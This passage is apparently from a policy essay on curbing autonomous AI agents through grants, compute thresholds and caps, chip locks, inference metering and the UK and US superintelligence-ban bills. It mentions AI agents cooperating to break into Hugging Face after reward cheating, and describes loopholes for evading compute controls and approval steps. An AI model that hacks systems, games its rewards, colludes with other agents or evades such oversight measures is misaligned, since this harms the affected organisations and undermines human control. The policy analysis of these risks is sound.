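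Public grants are too small to persuade the leading companies to stop building agents. A company that expects to earn $1 billion more from agents than from narrow systems won't switch for a $200 million grant. Grants also don't influence developers who never apply for them. But they can affect what universities work on and whether a credible alternative exists if lawmakers decide to restrict agents.

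### Where small sums matter

Training researchers is relatively cheap. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, $200 million a year supports 2,000 students. This could greatly expand a small field such as non-agentic AI, but some graduates will take jobs building agents. A five-year doctorate would cost $500,000 at that rate. If 60% of graduates leave for agent companies, the funder pays $1.25 million for each one who stays, and those who leave strengthen the companies it opposes. Funding permanent research jobs may do more good than funding more doctorates, because it would give graduates jobs outside agent companies.

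Researchers can also make a lot of progress on early ideas with small budgets. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025. About a year later, LawZero published its mathematical case for a safe predictor. Testing that case at full scale will take far more money. A sensible funder might give ten ideas $3 million each and reserve much larger sums for one or two that survive serious criticism. It should decide in advance what would count as failure, or the ideas with the best-known supporters will tend to get the larger sums.

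The best value may come from funding independent evidence on how much useful work people lose by using tool AI instead of agents. Nobody has shown this, and companies that sell agents have little reason to find out. Paying 400 scientists $15,000 each to take part in a month-long comparison would cost $6 million before overheads, or 3% of $200 million. If the scientists using tools did nearly as well as those using agents, lawmakers could restrict agents with much less fear of losing medical research. Advocates of restrictions would also need to know if the scientists using tools did far worse.

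Public money can also create good tests for narrow systems. Since 1994, organizers of a protein-structure prediction contest have asked teams to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy in this contest. Other fields could copy the format, which costs little compared with training a large model. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, Britain's AI Security Institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for the related purpose of protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks.

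### How redirection fails

A company or another government may replace the money that a funder withholds. The funder can detect this by asking rejected applicants two years later whether their projects went ahead. If eight out of ten of the proposed agents were built anyway, the policy has mostly changed who owns them. Private owners may also publish less, so society could end up with almost as many agents and know less about them.

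Applicants will relabel proposals, for example by calling an "autonomous laboratory agent" an "adaptive experimental workflow." A sudden rise in proposals labeled non-agentic after an earmark is a warning sign if the methods and budgets look the same as before. Reviewers could classify each proposal by its methods, without seeing the title or the applicant's label. Large requests for inference compute and access to many outside tools would deserve a closer look.

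Earmarked money can also be wasted on accurately labeled projects that would have been funded anyway. If $40 million of a $100 million earmark goes to protein predictors that would have won ordinary grants, the earmark has added only $60 million of new work. Funders could detect this by comparing total spending on such systems before and after the change, but not by counting earmarked grants.

The hardest failure to prevent is a narrow advance ending up inside an agent. ARIA plans to publish its proof tools as open source, and Dalrymple said that leading AI companies could train their next models with them. He argued that feedback from a proof-checking program would be much harder for models to cheat. That could reduce the kind of cheating that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also make general models more capable. An enzyme predictor is even easier to reuse, because an agent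 can call it exactly as a scientist would.

A funder could require a license that forbids using the predictor in unsupervised agents. Universities and large companies would probably respect it, while people running a private copy could ignore it. Keeping the predictor on a server would help the funder spot such use but would make it less convenient for every scientist. Once someone has released the model publicly, nobody can recall it, even if an audit shows that it ended up in an agent.

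## Limiting and allocating computing power

Every copy of a model needs chips to run, and training a large model can take thousands of them. A government can limit how much computing power, or compute, engineers use even if it can't control what they know.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why computing power is easier to limit than data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run needs a data center full of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and officials can count the chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies can make the chips. According to Aguirre, only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of them. He compares the chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard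 to produce, but says that manufacturers can build locks into chips.

Counting chips could also reassure a company that a rival without a large cluster isn't secretly training a giant model. But the rival could still be building agents on a small cluster, which causes much of the difficulty with compute policy.

### Thresholds in current law

Regulators measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the size of a training run is given in total FLOP and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second. A compute threshold is an amount above which some duty applies, whereas a compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed. The laws in the table contain only thresholds. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the European and state figures, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives those of the American executive order.

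| Rule | Amount | What it requires above that amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and security | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
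| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar safety and reporting duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Aguirre's reporting rule | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | Reports on all compute for training and running | Proposal |
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second | A ban | Proposal |

Tam, in *United States*, adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

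None of these laws requires anyone to train less, and a company that ignores them may not lose much. California's maximum penalty is $1 million. According to *AI scaling*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's use of chips, Anthropic's bill for computing power and the facilities behind it came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is about $1 million every 13 minutes.

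It is also unclear whether the European duties cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, writes that the duties generally don't cover internal research models or testing before release. But Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for systems a company uses internally. If Huijts is right, the duties start after some of the most dangerous tests are over.

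### From FLOP to chips

The length of a training run in seconds is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips times the speed of each chip. An H100, a common AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second on paper, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. At an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 10,000 chips reach the European threshold in

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

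and 100,000 chips reach Aguirre's training cap in about 289 days. The assumed speed seems realistic. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, for which the formula gives 67 days, and Rahman cites a Meta report that covers 54 days of that training.

The next table shows how long some real models would take to train on 100,000 chips. DeepSeek and Meta published their own compute totals. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The AlphaFold figure is derived from Aguirre's remark that the model used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4.

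| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 2 × 10^20 | 5 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 23 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days |

Estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, but it came out in July 2025. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year (likely between four and six times). Extending that growth from Grok 4 to December 2026 gives between 3.6 × 10^27 and 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Starting instead from GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, gives only 4 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The highest estimate is about 15 times the lowest.

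David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, estimates that the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He objects that a safety threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and so help the richest ones. A bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause training at the same threshold, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington* (2026). If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million and a 10^27 run about $1.4 billion, so Sacks is right that companies far smaller than OpenAI can reach 10^25. Whether that matters depends on what the threshold requires of them. A company that can pay $14 million for one training run can afford to file a report, but might not survive a long wait for a license.

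### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre's first cap limits the total compute that goes into any AI output, including the compute for preparing data, for fine-tuning and for any other models whose output was used in training. His second cap limits how fast a system may run, because a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people would be hard to supervise even if it weren't much smarter. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates of total compute each quarter and eventually attach a cryptographically certified total to each output.

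When he proposed the caps in March 2025, no known model had reached 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders can't tell whether that is still true. Since the cap applies to outputs as well as to new training, adopting it today might force companies to switch off models they already sell. They would resist this much more than a limit on future models.

The cap also excludes the computing power used to train discarded models when a company trains several and people choose which one to keep. A company could train 20 models at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best, and stay within the cap despite using 18 times the permitted amount.

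### Licenses and locks

A government can license computers instead of training runs, which lets inspectors act before anyone trains a model. Aguirre would require connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second to get regular permission from a remote authority. He estimates this is around 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of the newest chips of early 2025, worth $5 million. A well-equipped university would therefore need a license too.

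Licensing only the best-known laboratories would miss most of the world's AI chips, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies own many of the remaining chips. Ansari describes proposals that would make these companies check who their customers are and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

Chips could enforce some limits themselves. Aguirre describes several ways to do this:

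- A chip proves roughly where it is by answering a signed message. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal can't travel faster than light.
- A chip connects only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of the cluster.
- A chip performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until someone renews the license.

He thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want to be able to halt large training runs worldwide, are more cautious. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

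Even perfect locks on new chips would leave old chips unlocked. The AI computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up 40% of the world's capacity after one year and 16% after two. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and just 1% of those could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about six months. Chipmakers would have to lock old chips through software updates, which owners would have strong reasons not to install.

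### Why a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Rahman uses an estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year. The true rate is uncertain, so the table also includes a sixfold rate. Both columns give the FLOP needed to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
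|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

After three years, a company with 10,000 H100s could match today's 10^27 model in 107 days at the slower rate and 13 days at the faster one. At the faster rate, the training run would also fall below the European threshold.

Regulators can lower a compute threshold as models need less compute to reach the same capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to update the threshold, and note that the European Commission can already update its own without the full approval of Parliament. The panel would give new models a broad set of capability tests, and lower the threshold when a model matched earlier scores with less compute. For a restriction on agents, the most relevant test would be how long a model can work in a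 public scaffold without help. If models just below the threshold completed longer tasks every few months, the threshold would be too high.

But each reduction covers more people. A cap of 10^27 affects a handful of companies, while one of 4.6 × 10^24 would affect anyone with about $6 million to spend on renting chips. Faster chips make this worse, because they make a cluster of any given speed smaller and cheaper. Aguirre acknowledges that his limits could eventually apply to individual processors, and that compute may become largely irrelevant as a measure. He sees the caps as a way to gain time, which seems to be the most they can do, and they wouldn't gain much at sixfold progress.

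### Size and agency

A deeper problem is that a cap restricts a model's size, and a large model may not be an agent. Suppose LawZero needed 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a full-scale version of Scientist AI. Aguirre's cap would forbid it, even though the system is meant to have no goals. Yet someone could put a scaffold around DeepSeek-V3, whose training used a third of the European threshold and 1/300 of Aguirre's cap, then give it a goal and leave it running for a month. Narrow systems as small as AlphaFold would fall below all of these limits, but a cap would restrict the ambitious alternatives to agents, which need as much compute as agents do.

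Small agents are also improving quickly. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several tests. The restriction would have to cover such models to stop people from building capable agents at home, and a cap on large training runs cannot directly cover them.

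Aguirre intends the caps on computing power as a backstop against superintelligence. He doubts that they alone would prevent disruptive general AI unless they were quite low. For systems below the caps, he relies on licensing and liability.

He also hopes that caps would steer developers towards tools. He expects that a company with a fixed computing budget might use half of it on a general model and half on making that model excellent at a narrow range of tasks. Because developers could no longer get the same results from one enormous network, he thinks they would also build more systems out of separate parts that people can understand.

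A cap might have the opposite effect and encourage companies to build agents. A company that can't train a larger model can still make its current one more agentic by giving it more tools, more memory and more time to work. Recent history supports this worry more than Aguirre's hope, since companies turned chatbots into agents that could work for hours even though the models' perplexity didn't improve much. In the earlier game between two developers, a training cap could reduce the profits from both narrow systems and agents without closing the gap between those profits.

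Compute is more useful for deciding whom to inspect. Ansari considers training thresholds a reasonable first screen for models that might be very capable. A regulator could require anyone training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to disclose what they are building, then apply separate rules to systems that run for days without a human decision. This would allow large predictors, but the threshold would miss agents built on smaller models, so the rules on unsupervised operation would have to cover those too.

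### Limits on running AI

Agents do most of their work after training, so perhaps a limit should apply to inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. Ansari finds that the European, American and British thresholds he compares impose no duties on inference. In his hypothetical example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or trying each problem many times.

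*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With base-10 logarithms and both weights set to 1, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that uses 10^15 FLOP per answer scores 26 + 15 = 41, the same as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^17 per answer. The paper calls the measure imperfect. Someone would have to choose the weights, and companies would lobby for whichever ones favored their products.

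Aguirre's cap on running speed is too high to restrict ordinary agents. A language model does roughly two operations per active parameter (each adjustable number it uses) for every token. If a model uses 200 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second, it needs

2 × 200 billion × 100 = 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second

which is a tenth of what one H100 delivers. It would take 2.5 million such agents to reach 10^20 FLOP per second. The 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident would have needed about 5 × 10^16 if they were of this kind. That is a twentieth of the speed at which Aguirre would even require a report.

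His cap applies to a connected system, so 2.5 million agents working together would count as one system, but the same number with separate owners would not. But agents that are meant to be separate can still cooperate, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

A lower speed cap would restrict popular tools before it restricted dangerous agents. A chat assistant that serves millions of people uses far more compute than one agent that has spent a week breaking into a company. Limits on inference also quickly become less effective. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chips are also becoming better suited to agents. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

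Metering each run seems more promising than capping speed. At the rate above, one agent uses about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP in a day. A cloud company could stop any agent that reached this amount until a person approved more. This is close to a one-day limit on unsupervised operation, but harder to evade by running the agent faster. A developer could still divide the work among several accounts, or write a program that clicks "approve".

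Much of the technology for such controls already exists. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that major companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. He made the ratings himself, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The favorable ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government determined to cheat, and no cloud company can stop people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Monitoring customers' requests also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not, because the requests contain what customers are asking.

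### Splitting and copying

Developers might avoid a licensing rule by splitting a training run among many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between one organization using several clusters and a community pooling its computers. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a well-funded organization could exceed every current threshold this way, though the cost would rise steeply near the level of the leading models.

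Communities are much further behind. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest community training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute had been growing around 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that communities can assemble enough chips to do so this decade.

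Rahman proposes a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Whether countries could track chips across borders is a separate problem. Splitting a run across more sites adds people who might talk. If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of exposure in a year, and the chances are independent, the project has a 63% chance of exposure that year. Rahman also reports that efficiency losses grow with the number of sites, so splitting a run to hide it also slows it down.

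Copying a larger model takes less compute than training one from scratch. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A compute threshold that counts only the last training step would miss both methods.

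Aguirre proposes adding the larger model's compute to the copy's total. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 10^24 to train a small copy, the copy counts as 2.01 × 10^26. This works when a company copies its own model and keeps records, but it fails when a rival secretly trains a copy on answers collected through a customer account, because nobody can tell with much confidence from a model's weights which model it was copied from.

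However, copying also means that a cap in one country can slow development in others. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This partly answers the fear that a country that restrains itself will fall behind. The argument holds only while the restrained country leads, and only to the extent that its rivals depend on copying.

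### When a cap ends

Some people worry that the progress delayed by a cap would come all at once when the cap ended. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If companies kept building at that pace during a three-year cap, the largest data center would end up about 35 times as powerful. The first training run after the cap could then be 35 times as large as any before it, and developers would skip the intermediate sizes that safety researchers could have learned from.

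The jump would be real, but it wouldn't take developers any further than they would have gone without the cap, since they would have used the same chips to train larger and larger models over those three years. Most improvements in algorithms wouldn't be saved up either, because developers can use them in smaller models as soon as they find them. Those same improvements weaken the cap, so neither advocates nor critics can easily argue that both problems apply in full.

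A government could prevent the jump by raising the cap in steps. If it doubled the cap every six months, developers would need more than two and a half years to reach 35 times the original level. Chip owners would press for a faster increase, so it would help to write the schedule into the original rule. A limit on new clusters would slow the growth in the number of chips. But companies would still want chips to run permitted models, and most of those chips can also train new ones.

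Strict limits might also slow research, because people need compute to test ideas. Rahman assumes that under a very restrictive international agreement, efficiency would improve by 50% a year instead of tripling, which over three years is a factor of 3.4 instead of 27. Although this is an assumption, it shows how much the value of a cap depends on how fast research continues below it.

### Who gets the computers

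Caps on training runs miss much of what companies do with their chips. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went neither to serving customers nor to training the models it released, according to Epoch AI's analysis of media reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) therefore proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

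They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve one another faster and faster. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to make more durable rules. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around basic record-keeping, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

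The plan would slow the arrival of more capable agents, but it could increase the use of today's agents. In the plan's example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers mostly want agents, the company will have more than twice as much compute to run them on. Someone who fears only future long-term planners might accept that, but someone who wants fewer agents in general would need to direct the freed compute elsewhere.

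Governments could reserve time on computers they own for narrow and non-agentic systems. Aguirre mentions American plans for a national AI research resource and a new European foundation as steps towards public AI development. A public cluster wouldn't need to be enormous. By Rahman's figures, an H100 with its share of servers and networking costs about $50,000, so $200 million would buy nearly 4,000 of them, not counting electricity and staff. In a year they could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train two predictors the size of GPT-4 or to do more than 200,000 training runs the size of AlphaFold's.

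This would probably matter more to the enzyme laboratory than any cap. Its scientists could train a heat-resistance predictor in an afternoon and still have plenty of time to test other designs. A large predictor like Scientist AI would use most of the cluster, so the operator would have to choose between one big project and thousands of small ones. If a law also capped private training, a public cluster could be the only place where researchers were allowed to train a predictor above the cap, with inspectors present.

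Computer time is easier to supervise than grant money. The operator of a computing cluster can see which jobs are running, keep them off the internet and stop one that starts calling outside tools. The operator loses that control once someone copies a finished model elsewhere, but can retain it by keeping the model on the cluster and letting scientists send it questions.

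## Writing the restriction into national law

The operator of a public computing cluster can set conditions for the scientists who use it. But private companies own most AI chips, and only a law can bind all of them. In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Both bills would also restrict less capable systems that might lead to it, so they would affect agents long before anyone built a superintelligence.

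### Two ways to define the target

ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the British bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, predates that presentation, but Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes an almost identical definition from the version Sobel introduced.

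Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced the American bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsors the bill in the House.

The table compares the main provisions. Its description of the American precursor clause comes from Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the prison terms from the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the compute figure from Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

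| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned system | Could seriously damage national security by defeating the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Exceeds human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Precursors | Compute, four skills, and automated AI research | Six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence |
| Treatment of precursors | Monitoring of compute, compulsory precautions against improving the skills, and a ban on automated AI research | A ban on any system that shows even one trait |
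| General pause | None, though a minister can suspend particular activities | Above 10^25 operations, until a new department has rules in place |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Forced dissolution |

The British draft defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the people in charge. This definition fits the fear behind the bill, and nobody has to measure intelligence to apply it. But for the reasons Cohen gave about testing, an engineer can't check in advance whether a system could defeat the police and the army. An earlier amendment that Sobel supported had an even vaguer test. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend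 international stability".

The American bill defines the systems it covers by what they can do, but its sponsors' description of that ability changed within three weeks. On 3 September, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included any system that could match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or be easily modified to do so. Some chat assistants arguably meet that standard already. The release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across "most domains".

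Because both definitions of superintelligence are hard to test, the precursors matter more in practice. The British draft lists four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or where the person merely carries out the system's directions. An agent whose user approves every request without reading it would therefore be acting independently, while a predictor that explains a software flaw to an expert, who then decides what to do, would not.

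Not all the traits in the American bill depend on independence in this way. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A predictor with no goals could have the last capacity, because a system that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine might also help design a weapon. A full-scale Scientist AI would probably also need more than 10^25 operations, and if it worked as Bengio hopes, it might exceed human ability in most domains. The American bill could therefore ban the most ambitious alternative to agents, while the British draft comes much closer to separating agents from tools.

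### What would happen to a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code now runs most commands without asking. It could hardly defeat the British armed forces, so the ban on superintelligence itself would not cover it. Three other parts of the British draft might affect its developers and users:

- **Precautions (section 13).** Claude models have broken into real organizations during tests, so the models behind Claude Code very likely have the cyberattack skill. Having it is not an offense. But developers would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding the skill, and identify other abilities that carry over to it. Programming carries over to hacking, so it would be hard to build a better coding agent without breaking these rules.
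- **Facilitation (section 7).** Work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, even if the developer wanted to produce some benefit. Where someone's work has materially improved such a skill, section 8 also presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence, which makes recklessness easier to prove.
- **Automated AI research (section 14).** A programmer who leaves Claude Code fixing an online shop overnight commits no offense. An AI researcher who leaves it choosing and running training experiments may commit one, because the agent then has "material autonomy". This means that it shapes the goals or methods of the research and nobody approves them before each material stage.

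The researcher could stay within the law by approving each experimental plan in advance, even if the agent then ran every command alone. This seems a better rule than requiring approval of each command, because people would only have to make the few decisions that matter. Courts would still have to decide what a "material stage" is.

The draft covers work only if a substantial part of it happens in Britain or someone there directs it. So Anthropic could train a better model entirely in the United States and sell access to British customers. A minister could issue an emergency direction if the model's skills posed a material risk to national security. Each direction lasts up to six months, and the minister must give Parliament reasons before renewing it.

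The American bill would affect Claude Code. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the traits it lists, one of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason notes that METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and development. The bill also treats use inside the company as deployment, so Anthropic couldn't avoid the ban by withdrawing the product and keeping it for its own engineers. Courts would have to decide whether a subscriber "funds" the system.

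The compute trigger would probably apply too. Anthropic doesn't publish its training totals, but Sacks's estimate for the leading models is 100 times the bill's threshold.

### The complaint that today's AI is already illegal

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the American bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors claim that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill. The magazine also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly building better AI) once without defining it, and that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

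The sponsors' statements before the article suggest two answers that don't fit together well. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. In a television interview that Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* excerpts, he described the target as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. Few current products fit that description, but many more have one of the six traits.

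His written statement in September suggests instead that the bill is meant to ban some current systems. In Orlando Advocate's copy, he promises that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden ones. But it would be difficult to remove a coding model's ability to do AI research without damaging its other programming abilities.

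*Reason* seems right about how much the text covers. This breadth is a decisive objection for someone who wants to ban only future systems, but a much weaker one for someone who thinks the systems that broke into Hugging Face were already too dangerous. The sponsors would have a stronger case if they openly chose one of these positions.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against unchecked recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement. The British draft's test of material autonomy could supply a definition, because it depends on who approves the research plan and doesn't require anyone to predict what the research might lead to.

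### Opposition in London and Washington

More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It is exploring narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A year earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that Britain already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

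The bill's second reading, its first general debate, was due on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs debated it that day. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel also wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 next year, which wouldn't require his bill to pass.

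The Senate and House versions of the Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects improved in November, when, according to Landes, Democrats won both chambers. But President Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

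Trump's case against mandatory limits is mainly about China and economic growth. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations in September, and he said the United States was leading China "by a lot". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he promised in the same speech to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and not to stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He wants government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may not have meant the kind of system the bill bans. That week he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

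The administration prefers voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies that take part don't have to wait for approval, so the process shouldn't slow them down much, but any company can decline to take part.

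The worry about China is reasonable, because a rule that binds only one competitor can let the other take the market. But Trump's two claims about the race support different policies. If the winner takes everything and the race is close, any delay could be disastrous. The United States can take more precautions if it is far ahead, since in *Racing to the Precipice* the leader acts more safely as its lead grows. The argument about growth is stronger against the American bill, which would pause large tools as well as agents, than against a law limited to unsupervised AI research.

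Some people who fear superintelligence also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Making developers pay for harm

Aguirre would let developers build many agents but make the riskiest ones expensive by imposing strict liability for systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. This liability would be joint and several, which means a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible companies. Suppose an agent causes a $100 million loss, and a start-up with $2 million in assets wrote its scaffold. The victim could collect the full amount from the company that trained the model, which could then try to recover a share from the start-up. This gives model developers good reason to care what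 scaffolds their customers build, which a rule that judges only the model at release does not.

Liability works like the penalty in the earlier game between two developers, except that its size depends on the harm. A developer whose agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage faces an expected cost of $10 million a year. The developer can lower that cost by limiting what the agent can access, and regulators don't have to decide which limits are best.

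Strict liability is weakest where the harm is largest, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the same 1% chance applies to $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a company worth $20 billion expects to pay only $200 million, a fifth of it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though insurers limit what they cover. If Cohen is right about long-term planners, they might kill everyone, and no one could then be held liable. Strict liability is therefore much better suited to agents that handle invoices than to the systems that worry him most.

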